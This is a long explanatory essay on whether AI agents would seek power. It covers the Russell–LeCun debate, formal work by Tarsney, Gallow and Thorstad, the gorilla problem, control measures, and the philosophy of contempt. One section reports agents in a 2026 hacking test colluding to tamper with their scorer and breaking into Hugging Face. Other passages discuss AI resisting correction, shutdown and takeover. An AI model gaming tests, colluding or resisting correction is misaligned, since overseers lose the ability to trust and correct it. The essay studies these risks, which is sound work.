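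The penalty does not disappear in this way when the robot becomes more able, so the person's protection depends mostly on the penalty being large enough. If she is already walking towards the switch and *p* rises to 0.5, leaving her alone is worth only 0.5 to the robot, and a penalty of 0.02 no longer protects her. A penalty of 1 or more would protect her whatever the values of *p* and *q*, because the coffee would not be worth the penalty.

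The penalty also has to cover the right acts. If the designers penalise injuring her but not locking her in the garden, the robot can still get 0.999 by locking the door, which is a simpler version of Zador's force field.

### Safeguards and corrections

LeCun's main reply to Russell was that people would build in the penalty. He said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine yet foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Cars without brakes would kill people, so manufacturers fit brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi likewise asked why anyone would build a coffee machine able to kill people without also teaching it that coffee isn't worth a human life.

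Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time. He said the standard method in AI is to choose a fixed objective and optimise it, as social media companies had done with clicks. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to start making money before the work is finished.

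LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. He expected mistakes with AI, as there had been with early jetliners that lost their wings, and expected people to correct them. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had changed the objective because it was wrong, after putting it into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day.

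The Facebook example partly supports each of them, because it shows that competent engineers can give a very powerful system a bad objective and that they can replace that objective when the system cannot resist. LeCun thought their real disagreement might be about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective people could not change. If Bostrom is right that agents have a reason to preserve their goals, they would also have a reason to prevent people from correcting them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, worried that as agents become more powerful, each mistake in their objectives does more damage and leaves people less time to react.

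LeCun made several other objections in the same debate:

- He said that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, after which anyone can turn it off. Nobody took this up. It is true of a robot with one errand, but the person in Russell's case would already be out of action by then, and Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips shows how an errand might never quite end.
- He argued that a second machine, designed only to neutralise a rogue one, would win every time if it had similar computing resources. Russell called this kind of solution terrifying. Bengio took him to mean that the defensive machines would have weapons and might have faulty goals too. LeCun compared them to police with jurisdiction only over AI systems, which doesn't answer Bengio's point, because somebody has to make sure that the police have the right goals.
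- He thought instrumental goals were much weaker than built-in ones, and mentioned orangutans again as intelligent animals that don't dominate one another. But an orangutan has little to gain from running other orangutans' lives. In the coffee calculation, the strength of an instrumental goal depends entirely on how much it helps.
- He claimed that people could create an existential threat to humanity only by designing one explicitly. Russell replied with climate change. Nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, he said, but they pursued profit and outwitted everyone else for decades.

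Bengio also worried that, even without superintelligence, a person greedy for power might release a dangerous AI system or use AI to concentrate power in his own hands. In that case, the wish to dominate would belong to the human. On the main dispute, he suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem of faulty goals, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to human survival.

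Alexander Turner, who was trying at the time to prove theorems about power-seeking, thought the whole debate was confused. He thought the participants should have specified an environment and a range of goals an agent might have, then asked how probable it was that seeking power would be the best policy, or that training would produce a system that sought it. Russell had described one goal for which disabling a person was best, and Zador had replied that such cases were rare, but neither had any way of measuring how rare. Turner later warned that his own early work had treated training rewards as if they defined a system's goals. Rewards change how a system behaves, but obtaining them need not become its goal. Rewarding a real robot for fetching coffee therefore might not produce Russell's robot, whose only goal is coffee.

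### What follows when the goals are unknown

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how likely artificial agents are to seek power. He supposes that we know nothing about an agent's final goals, and models this ignorance by drawing its preferences at random. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance, rule out any pattern of preferences, or produce an agent that likes every outcome equally. The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own standards. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

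Suppose that one option gives the agent tea, and another lets it choose later between tea and coffee. If it prefers coffee, it will take the option with the choice. If it prefers tea, both options are equally good, so it picks one at random. The two preferences are equally likely (leaving aside ties), so the chance that it takes the option with the choice is ½ + ¼, or 75 per cent. Tarsney proves more generally that a random agent is more likely than not to choose an option that gives it everything the other option does and something more.

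He also proves a stronger result for options that let the agent take any odds it could have arranged before and shift them slightly towards any outcome it likes. A random agent then chooses the extra power with probability 1, and will even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Survival roughly fits these results, because a destroyed agent has only one future, and an agent that stays alive can have much the same future by doing nothing. Information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and computing power fit more loosely, because to fit fully they would have to help with every possible goal.

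In real life, one option seldom leaves open every possibility that another does. A woman who takes a job in Lisbon opens up some possibilities and gives up others. Tarsney also tries a looser definition, which compares the size of two ranges of possibilities without requiring the larger to include the smaller. On this definition, a random agent is never less likely to choose the larger range, but it is sometimes only equally likely to do so. He then proves that no ranking of *all* options by power can reliably predict what a random agent will choose.

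His proof can be turned into a raffle. Ten holidays are in a draw, and the agent will win one of them. It can either strike out one holiday, which leaves nine with equal chances, or add two tickets for a holiday it likes, which gives that holiday three tickets out of twelve. It isn't obvious which option gives it more power, and the better choice depends on its tastes:

- An agent that would enjoy nine of the holidays and hate the tenth should strike out the tenth. It is then certain to be happy, whereas the extra tickets would leave it a one in twelve chance of the holiday it hates.
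- An agent that wants only one of the holidays should take the extra tickets, which give it a one in four chance of getting that holiday. If it strikes out another one instead, its chance is only one in nine.

Someone who doesn't know whether the agent is easy or hard to please can't predict what it will do.

An agent that could simply pick its holiday would have no such dilemma. For any set of preferences, the power to bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as good as any other option, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that his results predict more about agents with a good chance of getting such power, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. They predict much less about agents with many strong rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet private life. The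 coffee robot likewise becomes dangerous as the people around it lose their ability to stop it. Whether any AI system could get so far ahead of everyone else is a separate question.

Power in Tarsney's sense need not be power *over* anybody. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that if any of them asked for a particular topping, the others would agree. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any power. But when people want different toppings and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting her pizza only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power among beings with different goals will therefore tend, at least to some extent, to reduce their power.

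Tarsney acknowledges that none of this shows what actual AI systems will want. Developers train these systems rather than picking their goals at random, and the training might produce systems that dislike seeking power. He also points out that a precise probability may not matter much in practice, because even a fifty-fifty chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

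### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it will pursue. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he won't try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail anyway. He also considers a superintelligence that only wants to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to develop advanced technology or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

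People sometimes reply that power would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply relies on knowing something about the agent's desires, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge. This seems right about downsides such as lost privacy or a guilty conscience, which matter only to agents that care about them. It is less convincing about the risk of failure, because failing is bad for almost any goal and greater ability can make it less likely.

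Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, and finds that in a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. To illustrate the last bias, suppose one corridor leads to a single room and another leads to two, and the agent's liking for each room is random. Its favourite room is equally likely to be any of the three, so there is a two-in-three chance that it is down the corridor with two rooms.

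He does not find biases towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. An agent that makes itself cleverer may even leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. He concludes that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of an existential catastrophe.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. In the tea example, the agent gets the same outcome whether or not coffee was available. Gallow thinks we should let the agent care about the route as well. A superintelligence calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to dismantle humanity. If two routes never lead to the same outcome, one option can't contain all the outcomes in another, and Tarsney's strongest results no longer apply.

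Gallow's description is more realistic, since agents can care about how they get what they want. Its drawback is that drawing desires at random makes a dislike of taking over no more likely than a liking for it. A system trained only to raise a score may care very little about how it does so, while one trained to refuse certain acts may care a great deal. We would have to study a system's training to find out which kind it is.

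Whether agents have reason to preserve their goals is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. For example, a man who stops wanting to finish a marathon at the fifteenth mile and goes home hasn't acted irrationally, because by then he no longer has that goal. Gallow's results and Bostrom's argument suggest that agents do have reason to preserve their goals. If somebody had offered the runner a pill at the tenth mile that would destroy his wish to finish, he would have had a good reason to refuse it. This may not show that rationality *requires* an agent to keep its goals, but the runner's reason for refusing is enough to make sense of the worry that an AI system might resist correction.

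Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how much power an agent would seek, and at whose expense. He separates three claims: that some things would help agents with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things, and that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Forecasts of catastrophe depend on the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would like more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

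An AI system could have slightly wrong goals without being dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of a system that values people drinking green tea a little too much. A forecast of catastrophe would be justified only if the system gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued something else so highly that it outweighed any harm to humans. In the coffee robot example, the designers would have to leave out the penalty or make it tiny compared with the prize.

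In Russell's example of how this might happen, someone asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives every living person tumours so that it can run its trials more quickly. In one real but milder case, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such failures tend to come from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

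This is good evidence that the model knows the right answer, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do partway through a long task that will be scored. Similarly, an employer who asks a job applicant about honesty in an interview learns only a little about whether he will file honest expense claims.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at hacking broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, these agents most often said they wanted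 to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others sought solutions to particular tasks, or infrastructure and passwords that the agents could share.

None of these reasons involves a wish to rule anybody. The agents overstepped their limits for a test score, and some of them sought extra resources to get it, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected. LeCun's 2019 objection to Russell that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous" was fair at the time, but it doesn't fit the hundreds of agents that organised an attack nobody had asked for.

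This one case refutes the idea that AI systems will stay within bounds as long as nobody gives them a desire for power. It can't show how often such things happen, or whether more intelligent systems are more prone to them. The agents were taking a hacking test, which made hacking an obvious means. The reasons an agent writes down also may not be what caused its behaviour. Almost all of the investigators' data came from a single week.

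The case doesn't establish the strong claim that Thorstad doubts, because harming a company to improve a test score is very far from seeking permanent control over humanity. But it still bears on his argument, because the models, if asked beforehand, would very probably have said that breaking into a company's servers to pass a test was unacceptable, and given sensible moral reasons.

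## Whether superior intelligence is enough to gain power

The coffee robot becomes dangerous once nobody can stop it. Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom think a large enough lead in intelligence would make machines impossible to stop, and both use gorillas as an example. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on what people do to their forests than on anything the gorillas do. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines, and he calls this the "gorilla problem".

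The comparison relies on four premises:

1. Humans have power over what happens to gorillas.
2. They have it because they are more intelligent.
3. A similar lead in intelligence would give any being similar power over another.
4. People will build machines with such a lead over humans.

If all four are true, humanity's fate will come to depend on machines. That fate need not be bad, since some people use their power over gorillas to protect them.

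Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses a version with chimpanzees and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, he points out, but the fate of mice was never in their hands. This contradicts the third premise as it stands. A defender could reply that intelligence gives a species such power only above some threshold, which humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. But then we need a reason to think that a further lead above the threshold matters as much as crossing it did. Superintelligent machines might stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees, or only as chimpanzees stand to mice. (Even human power over mice is patchy. People breed them to order in laboratories and still can't keep them out of the kitchen.)

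Carlsmith puts more weight on another difference. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. He doesn't assume this control will be good enough. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

### Culture and individual cleverness

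Carlsmith also notes that a single human, without help or education, might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their power more to shared culture than to individual cleverness.

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They copied the Yandruwandha in eating nardoo, a fern, but left out some of the steps that make it safe. They grew weaker while eating plenty of it, and both died. Knowledge can also disappear from a whole community. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors were no less intelligent than before, but they no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and did without them for decades until Inuit from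 Baffin Island arrived and taught them. Henrich also describes tests in which young children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from a demonstration.

So the second premise needs changing. Humans have power over gorillas because they accumulate knowledge over generations and act in large groups. Intelligence is still part of the explanation, because a chimpanzee raised in a house full of books doesn't learn to read.

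One reply is that AI systems can have culture too. Carlsmith observes that they could form groups and use technology. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects superintelligent systems to form groups much larger and more effective than human ones. AI systems can also learn from human writing, and their developers can pass on what one copy learns to the rest. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had already been cooperating, although nobody had asked them to.

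But copies also share their mistakes, so a thousand copies of Burke would all have prepared the nardoo wrongly. Systems with different owners and goals may compete instead of cooperating, and much human skill has never been written down. Henrich's evidence is a good reason to doubt that one brilliant, isolated machine could take over the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that thousands of connected machines could.

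### Clever people and power

Intelligence is only modestly related to leadership, which suggests that it is not enough to gain power. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of .21 between the two. Correcting for the narrow range of intelligence within many samples raised this to .27. Even at .27, intelligence accounts for only about 7 per cent of the differences in leadership between people. On that figure, someone with an IQ of 130 would, on average, be a better leader than roughly 70 per cent of people. Leadership was also more closely related to how intelligent a person seemed to others than to scores on written tests.

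Very high intelligence may even be a handicap. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton tested 379 managers in 30 countries and had about eight colleagues rate each one. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted such a peak, reasoning that people find it hard to follow someone much cleverer than they are. But the study measured colleagues' impressions rather than power, and relatively few managers scored far above 120. A superintelligence that knew about the effect could also learn to explain itself more simply.

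The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts being told that this would make powerful politicians the most intelligent people alive. He concluded that, by this definition, nobody had ever been more intelligent than Stalin. The definition treated intelligence and power as the same thing. We can avoid this by separating the ability to find a good plan from the ability to carry it out. A prisoner may work out how to reform the country's tax system but be unable to enact the reform from his cell.

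Patel thinks rulers are powerful because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them, and he notes that physicists don't run the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. But Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks this helped it build an empire. (He also relies on comparisons of average IQ between countries, which are weak evidence because richer countries feed and school their children better.) He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outwit everybody. His prediction resembles the gradual handover of decisions in Darrach's article about Shakey.

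One of Patel's readers replied that his argument depends on a human division of labour. Few people who understand physics can also win over a crowd, so physicists need politicians. Thousands of copies of one AI system might each have both abilities and all share the same goals. If so, we could learn little about them from the weak correlation between intelligence and leadership in humans.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

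In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, the political commentator Richard Hanania suggests that extra intelligence eventually adds little power. In his view, some problems, such as multiplying five by five, are so easy that great intelligence is wasted on them, and others are so hard that it barely helps. He thinks no amount of intelligence could get Xi Jinping to resign as leader of China, move to America and dream of playing for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania describes himself as "a complete novice" on AI and says he has little confidence in the argument.

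Taking over the world seems to him to be the hard kind of problem. Computers mastered chess by playing simulated games, which works because a simulated game of chess is a real one. A simulation of human society differs from the real thing, and a machine would need considerable control over the world to test it properly. Society also gets complicated quickly as it grows. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a party from three people to six raises the number of relationships from 3 to 15. A machine could proceed by small steps instead, but each step would be harder than the last, and the delay would give people and rival AI systems time to respond. An intelligent paperclip maximiser might recognise these difficulties and only try to make its company more efficient.

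Hanania later published some of his readers' objections. Several pointed out that killing people is easier than controlling them. A machine that released an engineered disease would not have to predict anybody's politics. Another noted that a driver can get from Los Angeles to New York without modelling every other driver. Hanania accepted this and withdrew his argument from complexity.

His point about easy and hard problems has another weakness. Even if most problems are too easy or too hard for intelligence to matter, the ones in between decide a contest. Two lawyers can both read the statute, and neither can make the judge forget it, but the one who finds the decisive precedent wins the case. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that small intellectual advantages can have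 large practical effects and compound quickly. It also argues that an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a human even if matching one nerve signal took a thousand transistor operations.

Pinker, whom Hanania quotes, doubts that thinking faster helps so much. Einstein's advice on international politics was to create a world government, and nobody would consider a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds instead of years. Pinker also thinks the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra term in a theory doubles the number of theories to check, a thinker who is a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten terms longer in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024. Scientists also have to wait for the results of clinical trials, however fast they think.

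Pinker's argument is strong against an omniscient machine that deduces everything without experiments. It is weaker against a machine that thinks better as well as faster, since Pinker agrees that progress depends on searching in the right places, and a better thinker might need fewer experiments. Some routes to power also involve little waiting, as when a hacker finds out in seconds whether a password works. Hanania himself concludes that if Pinker is right, a dangerous superintelligence would take longer to arrive but would still be possible.

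Both men also object to treating intelligence as a single quantity that flies have a little of and machines might have a lot of. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which is superhuman at some things and far below humans at others. Real systems may well be like this, but they can still be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can have trouble controlling even fairly limited systems if they use them on a large enough scale or connect them to important decisions. A machine that could break into any computer might be dangerous even if it were good at nothing else.

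### Limiting the power of capable machines

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that people worried about AI should talk about power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that modern humans can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools than their distant ancestors, not better brains. They consider AI another of these tools, so they think it should be compared with people who are using AI, and they do not expect AI alone to be meaningfully more capable.

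Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to disaster into two steps: AI systems become more capable and so acquire more power, and then people lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is unavoidable, so they concentrate on giving machines good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step by having engineers give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor and audit its work, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

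A limit on a system is really external only if the system lacks the abilities that would get around it. An accountant who isn't authorised to sign cheques can't empty the firm's bank account by getting better at accounting, but she might if she became good at forgery. The agents that attacked Hugging Face overstepped their limits by using the skill OpenAI was testing them on.

Competition is another difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, either the person will end up approving them without scrutiny or the firm will lose to a less careful rival. They also accept that in chess, a human working with a computer can do little better than defer to it. If many jobs became like chess, "people using AI" would mean people signing off on what AI had decided. They reply that few jobs will become like this, and that badly controlled AI makes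 too many errors to be good business. The argument about errors should hold for those that customers notice, and less well for those that appear only years later.

Their optimism depends partly on a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that nothing in evolution required humans to be as good at forecasting as possible. They answered that they had never claimed a biological limit. They think trained teams with simple tools can already get nearly all the accuracy that the available data allow. Even if they are also right about persuasion, that may not protect us much. Most people who work for a tyrant believe it is in their interest, and an AI system with money could pay people to work for it.

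*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts the matter in a simple formula:

*G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> is what AI systems can do, *C*<sub>control</sub> is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand and restrain them, and *G* is *C*<sub>AI</sub> minus *C*<sub>control</sub>. Nobody can measure these quantities, but invented numbers can illustrate them. If AI capability rises from 10 to 20 while control rises from 15 to 22, *G* goes from −5 to −2, so control still exceeds capability, but by a smaller margin. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep inventing new methods of control, but their critics doubt that these will arrive in time.

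In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast and found much the same dispute. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, rather than their values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI systems as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks people cannot control a superintelligence permanently and would have no second chance if control failed.

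### Advisers, mothers and infants

Less intelligent people often direct more intelligent ones. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who unified Germany, was by most accounts much cleverer than Kaiser Wilhelm I, and he regularly got his way by threatening to resign. Wilhelm could have accepted any of his resignations, but he had come to depend on Bismarck. In 1890 Wilhelm's 31-year-old grandson, Kaiser Wilhelm II, forced Bismarck out, and he could do so because the army and the civil service answered to him. The power to dismiss an adviser can therefore outweigh a large difference in ability, so long as the ruler is willing to use it and other people will carry out the order.

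Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate in physics, doubts that humans could keep a superintelligence in this position. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports a talk Hinton gave in Las Vegas that August. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He said the only model we have of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", and that developers should therefore give AI systems maternal instincts. He thinks most such systems would choose to keep the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. The tendency of agents to preserve their goals, which Bostrom describes, would then benefit humanity.

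Bismarck's dismissal shows that a mother and baby are not the only model. But the Kaiser had an army, and a baby has nobody to enforce its wishes, so Hinton's example may be the better guide to a world in which humans can no longer enforce theirs. "Controlled" is still too strong a word. The mother decides what her baby eats and where it sleeps, and its crying works only because she cares. The model describes a superior who has nearly all the power and is unlikely to misuse it. (Whether it would be acceptable to live under such a superior is a separate question.)

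Researchers would also have to work out how to build a maternal instinct into AI. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton urged them to work on this but said he did not know how to do it technically. The instinct would also need an unusually wide scope. A mother bear protects her cubs but is dangerous to hikers, and Hinton needs AI systems to care for every human. LeCun responded on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own plan, which is to build systems that can act only on objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails that include submission to humans as well as empathy. LeCun's response understates the difference between them, since Hinton, according to illuminem, thinks it misguided to try to make AI submit.

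TechCentral.ie (2026) objects that the proposal is sexist, though not necessarily in intent. The argument doesn't have to be about mothers, since a devoted father would illustrate it equally well.

Hinton has continued to defend the idea of AI mothers, including on Canadian radio in February 2026. He now presents the choice as one between AI mothers and AI assistants, saying that "an assistant is someone you can fire", whereas "you can't fire your mother". Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep the power to fire AI, while Hinton is planning for a future in which they have lost it. Other adults can step in when a human mother mistreats her baby, but in the future Hinton has in mind, only other machines could step in to protect people.

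## Contempt, pity and indifference toward lesser minds

If people could no longer restrain a more intelligent being, as Hinton fears, their lives would depend partly on how it regarded them. It would certainly know that they were worse than it at nearly everything. It could know this without despising them, although many people assume it would look down on them. A chess grandmaster knows she could easily beat her dentist at chess, but she may still like him and trust his advice about her teeth.

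### What contempt involves

*Contempt as a Moral Attitude*, by the philosopher Michelle Mason (2003), opens with a marriage in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Le mépris*. In Mason's telling, a playwright called Paul agrees to write a screenplay for a rich producer who has designs on Paul's wife, Camille. The producer offers Camille a lift in his two-seater and tells Paul to take a cab, and Paul urges her to go although she doesn't want to. She concludes that he is willing to trade her for his career, and she comes to despise him.

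On Mason's account, to feel contempt for someone is to see him as low as a person because he falls short of an ideal you accept. Contempt concerns who somebody is more than what he did once. You might resent your flatmate for leaving the kitchen in a mess, but once you think of her as "that slob", you have probably moved on to contempt. Contempt is a feeling as well as a belief. Camille, who despises Paul, finds his company painful and avoids him, but she doesn't necessarily want to hurt him.

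Her contempt has nothing to do with Paul's intelligence. If he had been cleverer, he would have had less excuse for not noticing what the producer wanted, and she might have despised him more.

The ideal in Mason's account covers what people can legitimately expect of one another, so it applies only to beings of whom we can expect something. We don't expect hens to keep promises, for example, so we don't despise them for failing to. Mason builds on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who contrasted attitudes such as resentment, in which we hold someone answerable for his behaviour, with an "objective" attitude, in which we see him as somebody to manage or cure. A nurse takes the objective attitude to a delirious patient who swears at her. A superintelligence might take it to all humans if it thought they couldn't help being foolish. It would then have no contempt for them in Mason's sense, though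 they might dislike being managed or cured.

Macalester Bell also thinks contempt is sometimes justified. According to the review of her book *Hard Feelings* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that contemptuous people dismiss somebody as a whole, rank him low by a standard they care about, see him as inferior to themselves, and typically withdraw from him. Mason doesn't think contempt requires seeing oneself as superior, because if it did, nobody could despise himself.

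A superintelligence could easily make Bell's comparison, but to feel contempt it would also have to care about the standard. A gifted mathematician may despise nearly everyone he meets if he admires only mathematical talent, but may look up to the man who cleans his office if he admires courage. If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence doesn't determine which standard a mind adopts. An extremely intelligent mind could even value its intelligence only as a tool, without admiring it or looking down on minds that have less.

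### Respect for standing and esteem for merit

"Respect" can mean either of two attitudes, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains that *recognition respect* means giving some fact about a person or thing its proper weight when deciding what to do. *Appraisal respect* means thinking highly of someone, mainly for their moral character. A judge who has lost all appraisal respect for a swindler may still show him recognition respect by making sure he has a lawyer and time to answer the charges, because he is a person with rights. Esteem is broader than appraisal respect, since we can also esteem someone for a talent that has little to do with character, such as a good singing voice.

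Intelligence is mostly a matter for esteem. When a woman discovers that her new neighbour can't do long division, she thinks less of his arithmetic. She has no reason yet to think less of his character, and even less reason to think she may park across his drive. The argument that a superintelligence would disregard us has a similar gap in it:

1. A superintelligence would see that humans are much less intelligent than it is.
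2. So it would have a low opinion of their intelligence.
3. So it would give their interests little or no weight.

A low opinion of someone's intelligence leads to disregard for their interests only when combined with a further judgement. A superintelligence would also have to think, for example, that only the interests of very intelligent beings matter, or that humans fail to meet an ideal they ought to meet. It might well think so, but another mind could notice the same difference in intelligence and disagree. Whether lesser minds really do have a lower moral status is a separate question.

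Contempt might also leave recognition respect in place. Bell argues that people can despise a man and still acknowledge his rights, as the judge does. Her reviewer is less sure, and thinks contempt is dehumanising unless it is mixed with some anger or indignation, because anger at least treats its target as responsible for what he did. They may have different kinds of contempt in mind, such as that of a woman who despises her brother-in-law but still drives him to hospital, and that of a slave trader for the people he sells.

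Bell defends contempt mainly because she thinks it is the best response to people who wrongly look down on others. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet's scornful refusal of Mr Darcy makes him recognise his arrogance and change. Tessman rejects this defence in her review of *Hard Feelings*. Whoever is right, the example shows that people can feel contempt for those above them, since Darcy is much richer than Elizabeth and higher in rank. People who lived under an arrogant machine could despise it too, though that might not help them.

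### Warmth and competence

*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) proposes that people judge any group by its warmth, meaning whether it has good intentions, and its competence, meaning whether it can act on them. This stereotype content model predicts that people admire groups that seem both warm and competent, envy those that seem competent but cold, pity those that seem warm but incompetent, and feel contempt for those that seem neither.

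The researchers tested the model on nine samples of Americans, most of whom rated groups such as housewives, rich people and welfare recipients on five-point scales. To get franker answers, they asked how society viewed each group, not for personal opinions. In the study of emotions, 55 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts, 50 of them women, rated how strongly 24 groups aroused feelings such as sympathy, jealousy and disgust. The table combines these ratings with the warmth and competence scores that an earlier sample gave the same groups.

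| Groups | Competence | Warmth | Pity | Contempt | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly people, disabled people, people with intellectual disabilities | 2.28 | 3.73 | 3.66 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Poor people, homeless people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 1.03 |
| Rich people, professionals, educated people, men, Asians, Jews | 4.29 | 3.23 | 1.37 | 1.76 | 2.58 |
| Middle-class people, students, Christians, white people, women | 3.78 | 3.79 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.57 |

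Elderly and disabled people scored about as low on competence as poor and homeless people, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups. But they scored much higher on warmth and received much less contempt. They even received slightly less contempt than rich people and professionals, who had the highest competence scores. These results suggest that low competence is not enough to produce contempt.

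As the model predicted, poor and homeless people received more contempt than anyone else, but it wrongly predicted that they would receive little pity. They received even more pity than contempt. People who seem cold apparently attract more contempt but not much less pity.

The sample was small and unusual, 55 students at one university, and they were reporting what they thought society felt. The groups also differ in many ways besides warmth. The competence scores measure a stereotype, and they correlated almost perfectly with a group's perceived status (.98 in one study), so people may consider the poor incompetent largely because they are poor. A superintelligence, by contrast, would be comparing itself with beings who really were less able. Still, the ratings are evidence that a gap in competence does not by itself determine how people feel about the less competent group.

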